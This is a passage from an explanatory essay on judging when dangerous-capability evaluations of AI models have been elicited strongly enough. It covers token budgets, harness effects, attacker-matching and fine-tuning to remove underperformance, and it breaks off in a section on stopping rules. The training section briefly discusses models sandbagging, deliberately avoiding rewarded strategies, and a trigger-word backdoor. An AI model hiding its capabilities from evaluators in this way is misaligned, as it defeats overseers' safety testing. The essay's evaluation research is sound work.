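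The token axis should be logarithmic. On a linear axis, the steady gain that AISI saw from each doubling of tokens on its cyber tasks would look like a plateau.

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the success rate in percentage points, and g estimates how many points a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. They call growth weak if g is below 1. This threshold is stricter with fewer runs. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, one success in the second half of the token budget gives g = 0.94, which counts as weak growth, and two give 1.9, which doesn't. With ten runs of a single task, one success in the second half gives g = 33.

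By this measure, all ten models that AISI tested on its 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. So were three of the five it tested on The Last Ones, at 100 million. The gains vary widely in other fields:

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
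| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows cover budget increases of very different sizes, so the gains aren't directly comparable. TerminalBench scores rose only 1.3 points when the budget increased by about a third, and all six models were still above the plateau threshold at the end.

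AISI also estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lets the best current models complete longer cyber tasks. The task length they can complete 80% of the time rises from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May 2026. But it is clear enough that a larger budget helps, and newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

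### A flat line at zero

The plateau formula has a serious weakness for null results. If a model never succeeds on a pass-or-fail test, its score is zero at both budgets, so g is zero and the curve counts as a plateau, however small the budgets were. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on giving models more computation, notes that curves stay flat when all the tasks are too hard, because models rarely reach a correct solution. A flat line at zero could mean that the model is nowhere near success or that it would succeed with twice the budget.

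Scoring partial progress helps to separate these cases. AISI divides The Last Ones into 32 steps and plots the average number completed against tokens used. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of completing each step and stops at its first failure. It would complete 2.3 steps on average and finish the whole attack about once in 90,000 attempts. If better elicitation raised the chance to 90% per step, the average would rise to 8.7 steps and the model would finish 3.4% of the time. A team making ten attempts with each setup would most likely see no completed attacks in either case, but it would see that the average number of steps completed had nearly quadrupled.

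Real steps vary in difficulty, and a single one can block every run, as happened in Cooling Tower in April. The average then stops rising at that step and provides no evidence about later ones. Evaluators can get around this by starting some runs beyond the obstacle, for example by giving the model the password it failed to find.

Evaluators can also ask whether the token budget was large enough for any success to be possible. Using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run of each task with the time a skilled human would need. The tokens required rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If the same relationship holds for longer attacks, it gives a rough minimum budget for them. AISI's models needed at least 30 million tokens for the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones, so an attack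 that takes an expert 100 hours would need between 93 million and 150 million. A null result on that attack at 50 million tokens would be very weak evidence that the model can't carry it out. This estimate extrapolates from a single cyber range, and AISI says that tasks vary considerably around the trend. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can complete stop changing as the budget grows.

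Another sensible way to choose a budget is to find the one with the lowest cost per success, but this can't be done when every attempt fails. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, recommends calculating this cost by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. It should fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. With no successes, a team can only put a lower limit on the cost. If ten attempts at $10 each all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, so the team can rule out only costs below about $39 per success.

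### What more money found on the Erdős problems

In Epoch AI's benchmark run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then tried the same version of Astra again with larger budgets and various changes to the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems at least once, and the computation cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

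The successful attempts on the three additional problems cost $363, $405, $617 and $1,384, so repeating the attempt at the original $300 limit would probably not have solved them. Even with a larger budget, Astra solved two of the three in only one of three attempts each, but it solved the two problems from the benchmark run in all ten attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra also made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, about three each, and solved none. This is weak evidence about any one problem, because a model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt fails three times in a row about 30% of the time. It is stronger evidence about the group, because if Astra had that chance on three of the problems, the probability of it solving none of them would have been only 2.6%. Epoch AI can therefore be fairly confident that few of the 56 were within easy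 reach of this setup, though not that any particular one was out of reach. An evaluator with only one dangerous task can't pool results across tasks in this way.

In some of the failures, the model may have found the right argument but used up its budget while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

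Epoch AI also gave Astra a larger budget than it intended. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software charged for tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as much. Failed attempts that appeared to cost $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI recalculated the costs and removed one solution from the score because it had cost $405. It couldn't correct for the effect on the model, because the software still showed about $140 available when the model had actually spent $300. Recording tokens as well as money makes errors like this easier to correct.

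By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including 12 that Astra had not solved in any of Epoch AI's attempts, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The solvers may have used models other than Astra, so we can't credit all of the new solutions to better elicitation. But a team that had spent $220,000 and concluded in September that AI could not solve those 12 problems would have been wrong within two months.

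### The same model in different software

A score can level off along one dimension of elicitation even though changing another would still raise it sharply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the same model on the same day, one for each of two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. The model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it thinks before acting, varied from none to the maximum.

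| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The model scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort when run in a harness other than the Standard one. An evaluator with only the Standard harness would have seen gains of 16, then 5, then 3 points from the last three increases in reasoning effort, and might reasonably have predicted a ceiling in the sixties.

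The costs also suggest that spending is a poor measure of elicitation. The 99.9% score cost about $7,000 less than the 62.7% score. On the Standard harness, the best score also cost the least, so plotting scores against spending would have made it look as if extra money made the model worse.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. On one game,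 no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The foundation believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A dangerous-capability evaluation has a different purpose. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so an attacker with an ordinary account would get them automatically. An evaluator who left them out would use weaker elicitation than that attacker starts with.

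Scores can keep rising with more attempts even when a single attempt has leveled off. METR staff expected models to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, because the models seemed so far from competent. But scores kept rising with the number of attempts, joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, an essay from METR staff. A single long attempt did typically level off, so a team that plotted only time within one attempt would have found the plateau it expected and missed the gains from making many shorter attempts and keeping the best.

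Evaluators should therefore check the slope separately for each dimension they have the resources to vary. Testing every combination is impractical, since four settings on each of six dimensions would make 4,096 setups. A more realistic approach is to start from the best setup found so far, raise one dimension at a time, and then combine the changes that helped. This can still miss changes that help only together, such as a larger token budget and a way to summarise history that no longer fits in the model's context window.

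### Matching the attacker

Evaluators can sometimes stop while performance is still rising, if their elicitation already goes well beyond what an attacker could do. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation, because a strong enough red team's best result is an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise ties elicitation to what realistic attackers could do.

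The comparison between evaluators and attackers has to cover skill, money, time and access separately, because a surplus of one doesn't always make up for a shortage of another. A hundred skilled contractors who can only send prompts can't reproduce what one person can do by fine-tuning stolen weights. Skill includes both knowledge of the dangerous subject and experience in getting models to work well, and a team of virologists may have only the first. Evaluators are most often at a disadvantage on time. METR's example protocol is meant to take a small team about a month, while an attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available. METR considers a month of failed attempts by a developer's own team to be moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort.

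The continued rise in success at 100 million tokens would be a very good reason to keep testing if the concern were a state, but not if it were lone attackers who could afford only 5 million. A team that rules out a hazard should therefore name the most capable adversary whose elicitation it believes it surpassed.

Judging whether elicitation was strong enough is harder when a developer releases the weights openly. Redwood Research's method assumes a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. If better scaffolds and training methods appear, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test with them and add restrictions if the result is worse. After an open release, the developer can still repeat the test but can't restrict the copies, so it would have to anticipate every later improvement before the release. Redwood Research doubts that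 a developer could build a red team to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

The number of groups trying to elicit a capability also matters. If 300 groups each have an independent 1% chance of finding a way to make an open model dangerous, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. If that group publishes its method, everyone else can use it.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning of its open-weight model

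OpenAI made a serious attempt at this problem before it released the weights of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which the developer trains its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. OpenAI trained one version by trial and error, with web access, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

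Both versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do, but the increase was not substantial. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even robust fine-tuning did not bring gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, to the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

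For elicitation meant to bound what human attackers could achieve, the study was unusually strong on training and skill. OpenAI used its own training software, which it describes as leading the field, and few attackers in 2025 could have matched it. The study was also right to test fine-tuning, since anyone who downloads open weights can do it. Prompting the released version alone would have left out the most obvious thing an attacker might do.

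The comparison with o3 supports the conclusion only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below the High level. If OpenAI under-elicited both models, gpt-oss could rank below o3 and still be dangerous. The comparison with other open models is evidence about how much one more release adds to the risk, not about whether gpt-oss has a dangerous capability. If every developer made the same argument, a series of slight increases in risk could add up to a large one.

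The study also couldn't include methods not yet invented, so Redwood Research's doubt fully applies to it. We can't use a null result from the best attackers of 2025 to bound what people will do with the same weights in 2028.

OpenAI gave an early draft to METR and other outside reviewers. METR (2025) assessed only the methods, not the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it. Its involvement is a reason to take the methods more seriously.

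### What a human would have cost

When evaluators know little about the attacker's budget, they can compare their own spending with the cost of human labour. METR's protocol sets the token budget for each task to at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it. If the model still fails, that is evidence that it can't economically replace human workers on that task with the elicitation used.

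METR considered a higher floor, since a model that can do something dangerous at 20 times the human cost might still be a concern. It accepted this point but chose twice the human cost for two reasons. That floor is enough to mostly rule out threats that require AI agents to compete with people on price, and agents at the time made poor use of much more computation. The second reason is out of date, because by March 2026 AISI and Irregular were finding that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on cyber tasks.

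Many evaluations spend less than the minimum under METR's rule. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, which costs $2,000 at $100 an hour, so the rule would require at least $4,000 per attempt. AISI's cyber runs cost less than $60 each at a limit of 50 million tokens. At similar prices, an attempt with 100 million tokens would cost less than $120, about a thirtieth of the minimum. Mythos Preview may have cost more per token, but it would have to be more than 30 times as expensive to reach the minimum. By this standard, the April null result on Cooling Tower probably came from a cheap test, even though 100 million tokens is one of the larger budgets in use.

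The essay from METR staff argues that such underspending is common. It defines adequate labour as spending until performance levels off or, where cost matters, until the AI has cost more than a human would. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, falls well short of this standard, because each task would take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, but a model's attempt costs a few dollars at most. PaperBench tests whether models can reproduce published research, and the humans in the comparison had four times as long as the models. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model. Some stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher. Raising the time limit won't help those agents unless the evaluator also gets them to keep working.

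METR staff say in the essay that they don't know how far spending more will help. They suspect that extra tokens help most when a task divides easily into parts or rewards trying many options that each take few tokens. They don't blame benchmark authors for spending less, since those authors may be unable to pay for more. But a benchmark that underestimates every model can still be used to rank them correctly, and a null result on a dangerous task can't be used that way.

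To save computation, METR's protocol lets evaluators cut short the harder tasks if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed. Evaluators should be wary of using this exception here. It is reasonable when those tasks would barely change an average score, but when the test is meant to find out whether the model can do the hardest task, stopping early means assuming the answer. The RE-Bench researchers also thought it was obvious that their models would soon level off.

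Even a test budget of twice the human cost may be too low for some threats, because attackers can't always hire the people they need at market rates. A terrorist group may be unable to hire a virologist at any wage, so it would be well worth paying 20 times a virologist's usual salary for an AI model that does the same work.

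## Allowing for elicitation methods nobody tried

Even if a team fixes every bug, runs hundreds of attempts and outspends any realistic attacker, the model may still have a dangerous ability that appears only with a method the team didn't use. Other people may already know that method, or it may not exist yet. More testing with the same methods can't rule out such an ability, so evaluators have to estimate the remaining risk in other ways.

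### Why repetition doesn't settle it

Let u be the chance that, if the model has the ability, only an untried method would reveal it. Suppose that each independent campaign with the familiar methods has an 80% chance of finding an ability that those methods can reveal, and never raises a false alarm. The chance that n campaigns all find nothing, even though the model has the ability, is

u + (1 − u) × 0.2^n

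The second part shrinks quickly as the team runs more campaigns, but the first stays the same. The table shows the result for three values of u. These values and the 80% detection rate are illustrative, not measured.

| Campaigns (n) | u = 0 | u = 0.02 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.100 |

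With u at 0.1, a fourth campaign would lower the chance only from 0.107 to 0.101. Reducing u helps much more. If u were 0.05, two campaigns would leave a chance of 0.088, which is lower than any number of campaigns can reach with u at 0.1. A team that can run one more campaign should therefore usually use it to test a method it hasn't tried.

u works like the broken tool in the earlier example, which hid the ability in every trial. A positive control can reveal a broken tool, but it can't measure u. As Redwood Research points out, such a test can only check for abilities that someone already knows how to bring out, for instance by typing the password.

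*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses how systemic failures, which affect every repetition of a test, bear on archaeological evidence, legal evidence and cryptography. Even a surprisingly low rate of such failures makes high confidence very difficult. Cryptographers check whether a number is prime by repeating a randomised test, and some analyses of these tests understated the false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2^80.

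A long run of clean results can give less confidence that a model is harmless than a short run. Suppose a harmless model sets off a false alarm in 10% of campaigns, and there is a 10% chance that a shared fault makes every campaign come up clean, whatever the model can do. With the same 80% detection rate, a team that started at even odds would put the probability of the hazard at 12% after three clean campaigns, but at 42% after thirty. Thirty clean campaigns would be surprising even for a harmless model, so a shared fault is the more likely explanation.

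Evaluators could in principle estimate u by listing abilities that older models turned out to have and counting those that every method in use at the time would have missed. To show with 95% confidence that u is below 0.02, they would need 149 abilities and no misses. Even then the estimate would probably be too low, because the list would leave out abilities that nobody has found yet.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state assumptions like this one, justify them and submit the justification to outside experts. Development would stop if the justification was inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify an assumption of adequate elicitation when the concern is misuse, as long as evaluators have better access to the model than attackers do. They see no current way to justify it for a model acting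 on its own. The formula helps explain the difference, because for misuse u only has to cover methods an attacker might find, while for an autonomous model it has to cover any circumstances that might bring out the ability.

### What better elicitation has been worth

A team can allow for untried methods by using a safety margin. It rules out the hazard only if the model falls so far short of the dangerous level that a typical improvement in elicitation wouldn't bring it up to that level. To choose the margin, the team needs to know how large such improvements have been.

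In 2024, METR measured how much GPT-4 gained from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and act as an assistant. The test used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or copying a simple web game. With a basic scaffold, the raw model completed about 5% of them. OpenAI's post-trained version from June 2023 completed about 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

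METR then tried to improve the agent itself by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing and editing files. In the final version, the agent proposed eight actions at each step and took the one that a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, scored highest. The success rate rose by another 8 percentage points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be between about zero and 16 points.

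METR says its figures could exaggerate the gains, because it chose tasks partly for being likely to show differences between these agents and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It says the figures could also be too low, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited public service and left many obvious techniques untried. A released model has already had its developer's post-training, so the 26 points matter mainly to a team testing an early checkpoint.

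Percentage points are also an awkward unit for a null result, because a score of zero doesn't show how far the model is from its first success. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use training computation as a common scale instead. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as

C′ / C

where C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation a developer would need to reach the same improved score without the technique.

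One of their examples is a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Researchers improved a verifier's choices by training it on whether each step of a solution was right, instead of only the final answer. This raised the score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times as much initial training scored 20 points higher with the old kind of verifier. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, the gain is

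200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's (2023) summary, which has the same title, puts the typical range at 5 to 30. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, which means many more people could afford to do it than to train a new model.

The gains varied widely between tasks. Cleaner scientific training data, combined with a majority vote among many answers, gave a gain of more than 2,000-fold on two mathematics benchmarks but only about 6-fold and 12-fold on two easier ones. Training on human demonstrations and preferences gave a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions but none on many other language tasks. A margin based on a typical gain would therefore often have been too small. Davidson and colleagues estimate gains for 14 techniques, of which at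 least ten exceeded 10-fold on the benchmark where they helped most, and at least four exceeded 30-fold.

Those comparisons may overstate how much the techniques help. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may report results on favourably chosen benchmarks. A compute-equivalent gain can also be large because extra training computation does little for that particular task.

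How gains combine is also unclear. Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain might give a 25-fold gain together if they fix different weaknesses, or still only a fivefold gain if they fix the same one. When the developers of AlphaCode, a program-writing system, added six techniques one after another, the share of problems that one version solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly. In an unfinished write-up for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risk, Eli and Joel tried to forecast how such gains grow over time but concluded that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on combined techniques and on tasks closer to dangerous capabilities.

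An evaluator can apply a tenfold margin by asking whether a model trained in the same way with ten times the computation would probably have the ability. If it would, the current model is too close to the dangerous level. This margin covers improvements of roughly the size and kind seen before. As with the 500-fold dose margin for TGN1412, it gives no protection if a new method triggers something the old tests could not trigger at all.

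### What reasoning models and newer software changed

The techniques in the survey date from 2023 or earlier, and developers now routinely train many of them into their models, including tool use, instruction following and step-by-step thinking. Adding those techniques again therefore won't bring the same gains.

The next large gain came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more initial training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early reasoning model. On three tests of science and mathematics, early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10. A 30-fold margin chosen in 2023 would therefore probably have covered this gain, at least on those tests, but a fivefold margin would not have.

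Reasoning models also made it easier to increase performance after an evaluation, because users can often get better results by paying for more computation per task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that one company's policy should explain how its safety buffer allows for this. Under the policy, the company may test more often or adjust its alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate.

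METR's 2024 agents levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas all the models in AISI's cyber tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. The 8 points that METR gained in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what better elicitation could add to a current model's score.

Newer agent software seems to have made less difference, at least in programming. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's standard scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. One of the standard scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Neither product appeared to outperform the standard scaffolds when running Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

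On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, by contrast, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning probably matters most when a task is long and the model has to learn the rules along the way. A team can't assume that a harness that is adequate for programming will be adequate for such tasks.

### METR's one-hour bound

Evaluators can also express a safety margin in terms of how long tasks take people. METR's 2024 example protocol sorts tasks into seven levels. Level 0 contains tasks that take a person 1 to 4 minutes, and each higher level covers tasks four times as long, up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator calculates the average success rate at each level and adds the rates together to get a total, L. The model's horizon in hours is

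H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent's success rates are 100% at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and 0% above that. The rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

METR proposed a bound it called very conservative. If a model's horizon was below one hour, it seemed unlikely that storing, using or releasing the model, or building a successor with up to four times as much effective training computation, would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. METR presented this as a judgement rather than a derivation, and said it could not yet defend a full set of rules linking scores to precautions.

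A one-hour horizon is far shorter than the tasks at the top of the scale. METR gives 128 hours as the typical length of a level 6 task, and its example is finding a vulnerability in a network, writing a worm that exploits it and taking control of the network's computers. The bound covers only risks from models that act autonomously. A model with a short horizon might still give dangerous advice to someone making a biological weapon.

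The fourfold allowance is smaller than most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues found. A developer relying on the bound to release a model's weights would therefore need to consider whether a single new elicitation method could produce a fourfold gain.

Leading models have since become too capable for the bound to apply. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR calculates this newer figure differently, as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but even the low end is above an hour. Claude Mythos Preview has completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones.

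METR had to use a different argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small further improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous through autonomous replication or the automation of AI research. It then argued that the new model was a small improvement of this kind, because its time horizon was on trend and OpenAI had made no critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or means of acting.

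This argument can work for a more capable model, but it depends on the earlier judgement. If METR had missed an ability in GPT-5, it could miss the same ability in the successor. The argument also depends on information that only the developer has. METR got some of this under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

### Estimating unseen outcomes from rare ones

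Software testers also have to decide when to stop looking for something they haven't found. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software being tested to see whether any make it misbehave. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts for fuzzing the statistical methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If a survey keeps finding species that appear only once, it has probably missed others.

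The Good-Turing estimate puts this into a formula. The chance that the next observation will be of a new type is approximately

f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose a team classifies the outcomes of 200 runs, and 12 of the runs each show a type of failure that appears only once. About 6% of further runs should then show a new type. Twelve is a small count, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

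Böhme tried this on a program that handles images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the program had appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, it was less than 1 in a million, and the tester could expect to wait 15 minutes for the next new path, up from 1.5 minutes at 12 hours.

A related formula, also from ecology, estimates how many types remain unseen. For a large sample it is approximately

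f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If 6 failure types had appeared twice in the 200 runs, the estimate would be another 12 unseen types. This could help a team apply METR's rule for ending elicitation, which depends partly on whether new types of failure keep emerging.

The estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance of a dangerous success on the next run, because a first success would be a new type of outcome and can't be more likely than new types in general. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) uses the same reasoning for software bugs, which can't be more likely to appear than new code is. In the example, though, this limit is about 6%, which is looser than the 1.5% upper bound that the zero-success formula gives for 200 independent failures.

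When testers build on what they find, the chance of a new type is more useful than the zero-success formula, which assumes a constant chance of success. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and modify them to reach more, as a red team might keep refining a promising prompt. The chance of finding a particular error can then rise during the campaign. According to *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, the usual estimators substantially understate the risk in such campaigns, and an engineer who relies on them may stop far too early. Reaching an acceptable risk could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

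*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method to language models, to estimate how many theorems a model could state but hasn't yet. The method predicts how many new items would appear if the researchers asked t times as many additional questions. The analyst chooses a cut-off, k, that limits the estimate. With k = 2 and t = 100, the estimate of unseen items can't exceed about seven times the number already seen, however many the model could state.

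None of these methods can estimate what an elicitation method that nobody has invented would find. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out the basic guarantee, which assumes that every observation comes independently from the same distribution, and a new method changes that distribution. Böhme likewise says that his estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and compares the fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh.

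An evaluator could therefore get an estimate of zero by using a weak method. If a model failed the first level of a game in the same way 200 times, no failure type would have appeared only once, and the Good-Turing estimate would be 0%. The evaluator could not have predicted from this estimate, however many runs it included, that changing two settings would let GPT-5.6 Sol complete one of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

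### Training the model on the task

A team can also train the model on the dangerous task or on similar ones. Training can find ways of using the model's abilities that nobody would think to put in a prompt, so it can cover many untried methods at once. Redwood Research sets out three conditions under which this removes underperformance, so that the score can serve as an upper bound:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
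2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. The penalty is enough to remove it.

A model can underperform by sandbagging, but also out of habit, for example by imitating how a person would do a task when the model has a better way.

The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a team has ten dangerous tasks and randomly chooses five for training. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training has no underperformance to correct. The team could use training tasks closer to the test tasks, but doing so might teach the model something new. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever its prompt contained "2024".

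*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviour more likely from expanding what a model can do. Neither training on demonstrations nor reinforcement learning fits entirely into one category. Good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, may do no more than amplify existing behaviour if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

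If a model's weights are open, it hardly matters whether training revealed an ability or created it, because an attacker can do the same training. If users can only send prompts, a success after fine-tuning may overstate what they could achieve. A failure after fine-tuning is still stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure before it, as long as the training hasn't damaged the model.

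The second condition depends on people being able to demonstrate or recognise good work. On the RE-Bench research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to copy the experts could have made them worse. People can partly make up for this with extra effort, for example by spending a week demonstrating or grading something the model does in five minutes.

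The third condition can fail because good demonstrations are expensive and the team can afford only a few. Rare underperformance also has little effect on the average error, so the training may leave it in place. With reinforcement learning that rewards only complete success, the model learns nothing until it succeeds at least once, which is an especially serious problem after a null result. If the model would succeed once in 10,000 attempts and the training includes 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the training never sees a success. The team can reduce this problem by giving partial credit or starting with easier versions of the task.

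A model could also deliberately avoid the strategies that would work, so that the training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests telling the model to try particular strategies and checking that it does so competently. This works only for strategies that somebody has thought of. Someone may also later build better tools for the fine-tuned model, so a failure after training lowers u, but not to zero.

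### Whether large gains are still hidden

Researchers disagree about how much remains to be found in a model whose developer has already trained it well. METR's 2024 experiment is evidence that large gains are hard to find. METR made a serious effort to improve its agent and gained 8 points, compared with 26 from OpenAI's post-training. With the same model, two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's simplest scaffold. The 2026 comparison with Claude Code and Codex is further evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to improve their coding products, so they would probably have found any simple software change that produced a large gain.

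Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding and combining cheap improvements. The tenfold gain from early reasoning models and the ARC-AGI-3 results support this prediction. METR also expected "substantial headroom" beyond what its own elicitation had achieved. In METR's post-training experiment, the gain from OpenAI's post-training was about the same as the gain from a new generation of model, and METR's own improvements added much less. This doesn't support the stronger claim in *Frontier Lag*, which cites METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation makes much more difference than the model version.

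Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a hidden capability. OpenAI produced its early reasoning models by further training, which ordinary users of GPT-4o could not have done. Someone concerned only about those users could reasonably regard o1 as a new model, but for someone concerned about stolen or open weights, the possibility of similar training is part of the risk from the original model.

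The evidence also comes from tasks that differ from the dangerous ones. Developers train heavily on programming, where software can check the results, so they have probably found most of the easy gains there. METR warned in 2024 that dangerous tasks might be further from what OpenAI had optimised for and might leave more room for improvement. A team could use METR's results to argue for a low value of u after a null result on a programming task, but it would need other evidence for a hazard in biology or industrial control.

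A small average gain can include a large change on one task. If METR's 195 tasks had counted equally, an average gain of 8 points could have meant that about 16 of them went from certain failure to certain success. Evaluators with a null result on a dangerous task need to know whether it would be one of those 16, which they can't learn from the average.

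## Setting the stopping rule

However well a team tests a model, some chance remains that it has the dangerous ability. After a null result, the team can do one of three things:

- stop, which means treating the hazard as absent and leaving out the safeguards against it;
- test further and put off the decision; or
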